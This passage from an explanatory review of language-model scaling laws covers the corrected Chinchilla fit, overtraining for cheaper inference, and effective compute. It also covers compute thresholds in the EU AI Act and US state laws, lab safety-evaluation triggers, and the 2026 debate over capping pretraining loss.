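Rounding accounts for the gap between the first two rows. The paper printed β as 0.28, but its source files contain 0.2849, and a small change in an exponent matters when D is in the trillions. The rest of the error came from the fitting program, which averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this.

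The early stop also explains why the paper gave an implausibly narrow range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovers the data again with a different method and finds an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval more than forty times as wide as the published one.

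The error did not affect Chinchilla because DeepMind had chosen the top of its range, close to what the corrected formula recommends. A developer who followed the printed constants would not have done much worse either. By the refit, 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens give a loss only 0.007 above the minimum, equivalent to wasting about a fifth of the compute. An IsoFLOP curve is nearly flat around its minimum, so mistakes add little to the loss, but the exact minimum is hard to locate.

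The correction undoes the most dramatic result in the data-shortage argument. With the new constants, an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's text would have a loss of 1.949, lower than Chinchilla's 1.974. But Gopher's data term is still 2.6 times its size term, so a shortage of text raised Gopher's loss far more than a shortage of parameters did.

### Whether the ratio holds for larger budgets

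Besiroglu and colleagues found that, at budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more, their fit was consistent with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The original runs therefore support 20 tokens per parameter well near Chinchilla's scale, but only loosely at the scale of the largest recent models.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the rule held despite errors in the data. The parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper differed by up to 15.2 percent from those implied by the models' listed dimensions. When Schaeffer's team refitted the formula with three different sets of counts, the best ratio stayed near 20 for all three. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but kept it constant across budgets. Adding a fixed number to every count made the ratio rise or fall with compute, much as leaving out embeddings had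 done in Kaplan's study. They concluded that developers can still rely on the rule.

That conclusion covers only errors in the parameter counts. All the refits used Hoffmann's runs and formula, so they could not test whether other training data or another formula would give a different ratio. Li and colleagues found that such choices strongly affect the ratio. For budgets above 10^22 FLOP, the predicted optimum was below 18 tokens per parameter when they fitted the formula only to models with at most 18, and above 22 when they used only models with at least 22.

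In August 2026, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, challenged the formula itself. Hoffmann's version adds the size term and the data term, which implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. The researchers, at Meta, estimated the slopes of the loss directly from a public set of 404 training runs called Farseer and found that extra text helps large models more. They proposed a formula with one additional constant, k:

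L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, the new formula is the same as Hoffmann's. The best fits had k between 0.31 and 0.45 on Farseer and on a set of Meta's runs. On Meta's runs, the new formula cut the average error in predicting the largest held-out models from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent. On Farseer, it cut that error only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent, though the gains were larger for models closer to the fitted range.

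The recommended model depends heavily on the choice of formula. When fitted to the Farseer data and extended to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, Hoffmann's formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter, or 94 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. The new formula gives 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, or roughly 410 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens to 290 billion trained on 12 trillion. Estimates from the slopes, which use neither formula, agree with the new formula's range.

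The old rule of thumb therefore does better in this test than the formula behind it, at least on Farseer. But the budget in the example is nearly 5,000 times that of the largest run used in the fitting. The trend also differs between datasets: as compute grows, the best ratio falls on Farseer but rises on Meta's own runs. On the original Chinchilla runs, k is about 0.77 and the new formula predicts losses about as well as the old one, so the results do not contradict Schaeffer's. Videau and colleagues think training settings such as batch size and learning rate may explain part of the variation between datasets. If so, developers need to measure the best ratio with their own data and training setup rather than rely on someone else's experiments.

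## 2023 to 2026: Compute budgets in model design, regulation and lab policy

The 20-to-1 rule does not account for the cost of running a model after training, which for a popular chatbot can exceed the cost of training. Developers therefore began to train smaller models on much more text than the rule recommends. In the same years, governments and AI companies began to apply safety rules to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. By late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist was proposing limits on pretraining loss as well.

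### The cost of running a model

Kaplan's group had remarked in 2020 that a smaller model is cheaper to run. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the remark into a calculation. A model in use needs only the forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If users will put U tokens through the model over its lifetime, the total is

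C = 6ND + 2NU

Sardana's group fixed the loss and looked for the N and D that make this total smallest, whereas Hoffmann's group had fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. The example below compares two models that reach the same loss, for a developer who expects 200 billion tokens of use. Compute is in units of 10^21 FLOP.

| | 7 billion parameters | 5.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
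| Training tokens | 276 billion | 367 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 39 | 68 |
| Compute for training | 11.59 | 11.89 |
| Compute for use | 2.80 | 2.16 |
| Total | 14.39 | 14.05 |

The smaller model costs slightly more to train and 23 percent less to run, for a saving of 2.4 percent overall. (The larger model is the compute-optimal one. Its ratio is 39 and not 20 because Sardana's group used Hoffmann's original constants, before the correction.)

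The saving grows with demand. If a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects 2 trillion tokens of use, training a model with 7 billion parameters for longer saves 17 percent of the compute. The saving in money is larger still, because a model writes its answers one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip idle. Sardana and colleagues assumed 1 percent utilization for writing and 50 percent for training. With 2 trillion tokens of use, a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters wastes only 1.3 percent of its FLOP compared with the model of equal quality that uses the least compute, but it costs 36 percent more than the cheapest one.

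The method depends on small models continuing to learn from very long training. The researchers trained 47 models on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss kept falling across that range. However, a formula fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra text would reduce the loss. The method also requires a developer to guess, before training, how much people will use the model.

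### How far developers overtrain

Open models now train on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter. The counts in the table below come from *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) for OLMo 3, *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) for Qwen3, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) for MiniMax-M2, and "ÜberWeb" for Trinity Large. All but OLMo 3 are mixtures of experts, so the table gives tokens per active parameter and per total parameter.

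| Model | Year | Tokens | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per parameter, all counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 2025 | 6 trillion | 7 billion | 860 | 860 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 36 trillion | 3.3 billion | 10,900 | 1,180 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 2025 | 29.2 trillion | 9.8 billion | 2,980 | 127 |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 trillion | 13 billion | 1,310 | 43 |

High ratios of training tokens to parameters are common among models with published figures. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, examined 257 base models whose developers had published both parameter and token counts. For dense models, which use every parameter for every token, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. For mixture-of-experts models,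 it was 1,640 tokens per active parameter. The leading closed models are missing because their developers publish neither number.

By Besiroglu's corrected formula, a compute-optimal model could match OLMo 3 7B's loss with about 26 billion parameters and 495 billion training tokens, using 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Training OLMo 3 7B took 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3.3 times as much, but the larger model would need 3.7 times as much compute for each token in use. OLMo 3 7B therefore uses less compute in total after about 4.7 trillion tokens of use. This estimate is rough because OLMo's training text differs from Chinchilla's, and the true break-even point is probably later, given what Sardana's group found about long training.

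### Budgets beyond pretraining

Reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, has its own compute budget. The model generates many attempts at a problem, and training reinforces the behavior that led to success. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, and the 6ND estimate for pretraining doesn't include it. Models trained this way also tend to write out long reasoning before they answer. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a reply with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as much compute as a direct reply of 100 tokens.

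A user can also spend compute on repeated attempts. If a model solves a certain problem 30 percent of the time, ten independent attempts have a 97 percent chance of including a correct answer. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the compute used for repeated attempts to Hoffmann's formula. A model with 7 billion parameters can make ten attempts with the compute that a model with 70 billion uses for one. When the compute available for attempts was fixed, the best model was much smaller and more heavily overtrained than under Hoffmann's rule. The experiments used only models with fewer than a billion parameters and fairly easy questions, and they counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, even if the user could not tell which one.

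### Effective compute

Developers also get more out of each FLOP as their methods improve, and effective compute is meant to account for this. If a laboratory trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and its methods need a third of the compute that the reference year's methods needed to reach the same loss, the model's effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The measure works best if an improvement multiplies compute by the same factor in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that for the most important improvements, the factor differs between small and large runs. They started from an earlier estimate that language model methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed individual improvements from a small transformer, they found that most had raised efficiency by less than a factor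 of two, and that all the improvements they tested had together raised it by less than a factor of ten.

The larger gains came from two changes whose value grows with compute. One was the replacement of the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, by the transformer. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient at one level of loss and 29 times at a lower, more expensive one. The other was the replacement of Kaplan's rule by Chinchilla's. The two rules diverge as budgets grow, so the gain rises. Besiroglu's formula, applied to three of the divisions that Kaplan's rule recommends, shows how:

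| Kaplan's division | Compute it takes | Compute for the same loss, best division | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.6 × 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 1.01 times |
| 37 billion parameters, 69 billion tokens | 1.5 × 10^22 | 9.3 × 10^21 | 1.6 times |
| 310 billion parameters, 150 billion tokens | 2.8 × 10^23 | 9.0 × 10^22 | 3.1 times |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute levels, switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's gave a 3.7-fold gain, and switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Together, on a logarithmic scale, these make up 88 percent of the 3,360-fold progress the study could account for. Both estimates are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters. For the 3.7-fold estimate, they also assume that developers had followed Kaplan's rule, which OpenAI did not strictly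 do with GPT-3.

Progress looks slower at a small, fixed scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined each year's public training recipe with each year's public dataset, at up to 10^19 FLOP. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year, compared with roughly threefold a year in the reassessment of Cotra's forecast.

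The difference matters to people who expect AI to improve its own methods even without more chips, because gains that depend on growing compute would then stop. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and that compute grows too little in that time to distort the result. He says only the companies have the data to settle this.

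### Compute lines in law

Four rules have used a training-compute line to pick out the models that need most attention.

| Rule | Line | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, reduce "systemic" risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Report training plans and safety tests to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
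| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The European Union presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold. California counts the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with pretraining, and applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

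The case for compute thresholds is mostly practical. A developer can calculate its training compute before it starts, so it knows in advance which duties will apply, and a regulator can check the figure against chips and running time. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 220 million hours on A100 chips at 40 percent utilization, so nobody crosses that threshold by accident, and it is out of reach for universities and nearly all small companies. Benchmarks don't offer the same certainty, because a model's abilities are unknown until someone has trained and tested it. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on this basis, as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

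The case against compute thresholds is that the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP in August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, would take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, and the Act's presumption would no longer cover it. Overtraining has the opposite effect, because it raises a model's compute above what its performance requires. OLMo 3 7B used over three times the compute needed to reach its loss. MiniMax-M2's pretraining comes to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the Act's threshold. Training totals also exclude the compute used for reasoning when people later run the model.

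The compute thresholds still identify the largest developers. xAI's Grok 4, trained with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, used fifty times the European threshold and five times the American ones. The thresholds are a poor guide to which smaller models are safe, and they become less reliable with every year that legislators go without updating them.

### Effective-compute triggers in lab policies

AI companies tried to account for better methods by basing their safety evaluation schedules on effective compute. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new evaluations at every twofold increase, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at every fourfold increase. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for every sixfold increase. At the 10.7-fold annual growth that John Crox estimated, these increases take about three and a half, seven and nine months, respectively.

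Labs have largely dropped these triggers. OpenAI's April 2025 revision ties evaluations to the models it plans to deploy, Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision refers to regular evaluation, and Anthropic's February 2026 version centers on periodic risk reports. The measure was weak as a public commitment because outsiders would need to know the efficiency gain to check it, and Gundlach's results imply that this gain depends on the reference method and scale chosen.

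### The 2026 proposal to limit loss

A limit on loss avoids that problem, because loss reflects methods and data as well as compute. In November 2026, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models, which companies normally keep secret. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough.

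OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had held out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The differences look tiny, but perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 takes a model from the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens to that of choosing among 2.1. (Code is more predictable than prose, so these losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's.)

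Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the loss data. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under a power-law scaling law, the yearly fall should instead shrink if compute grows by a constant factor each year, because the reducible part of the loss then falls by a constant percentage.

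One explanation for the bend in the curve is that AI has sped up pretraining research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a more ordinary one, pointing out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. gw suggests that OpenAI then fixed its problems, applied a backlog of improvements and used chips it already had for several larger runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around the bend as two years of research arriving at once. gw calls this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat", which seems right. It also fits the flat stretch before the bend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

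The published charts don't show which of the two explanations is right, because they plot loss against date rather than compute. On a plot of loss against compute, a company's new models would lie further along its old curve if it had only resumed scaling, and below that curve if its methods or data had improved. Raschka (2026) asked for this plot in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. It would still leave part of gw's account untested, because a backlog of human research would lower the curve just as AI research would.

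Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's own losses, again by date. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports two of the objections: that a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which can be large. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

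Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent (95 percent interval 35 to 75) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. If the same holds for closed models, a cap would at best roughly halve the pace of progress. The real effect could well be smaller, because companies under a cap would move people and chips into reinforcement learning. Ivanov also got similar results with code and web text, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's curve fell only because newer models train on more code.

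The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down, supports the proposal to limit pre-training perplexity but prefers other proposals. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn that companies could game the measure. In their extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that, but they might miss an odd tokenizer or a change of training objective. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also think that reinforcement learning alone may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

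Their larger worry is that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them. Someone could steal the unused methods, and a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues reply that a delay is still worth having unless the harm from the later burst outweighs the benefit of the time gained, and that some limits might last or loosen only gradually. They would favor the proposal much more if it also limited research on pretraining methods.
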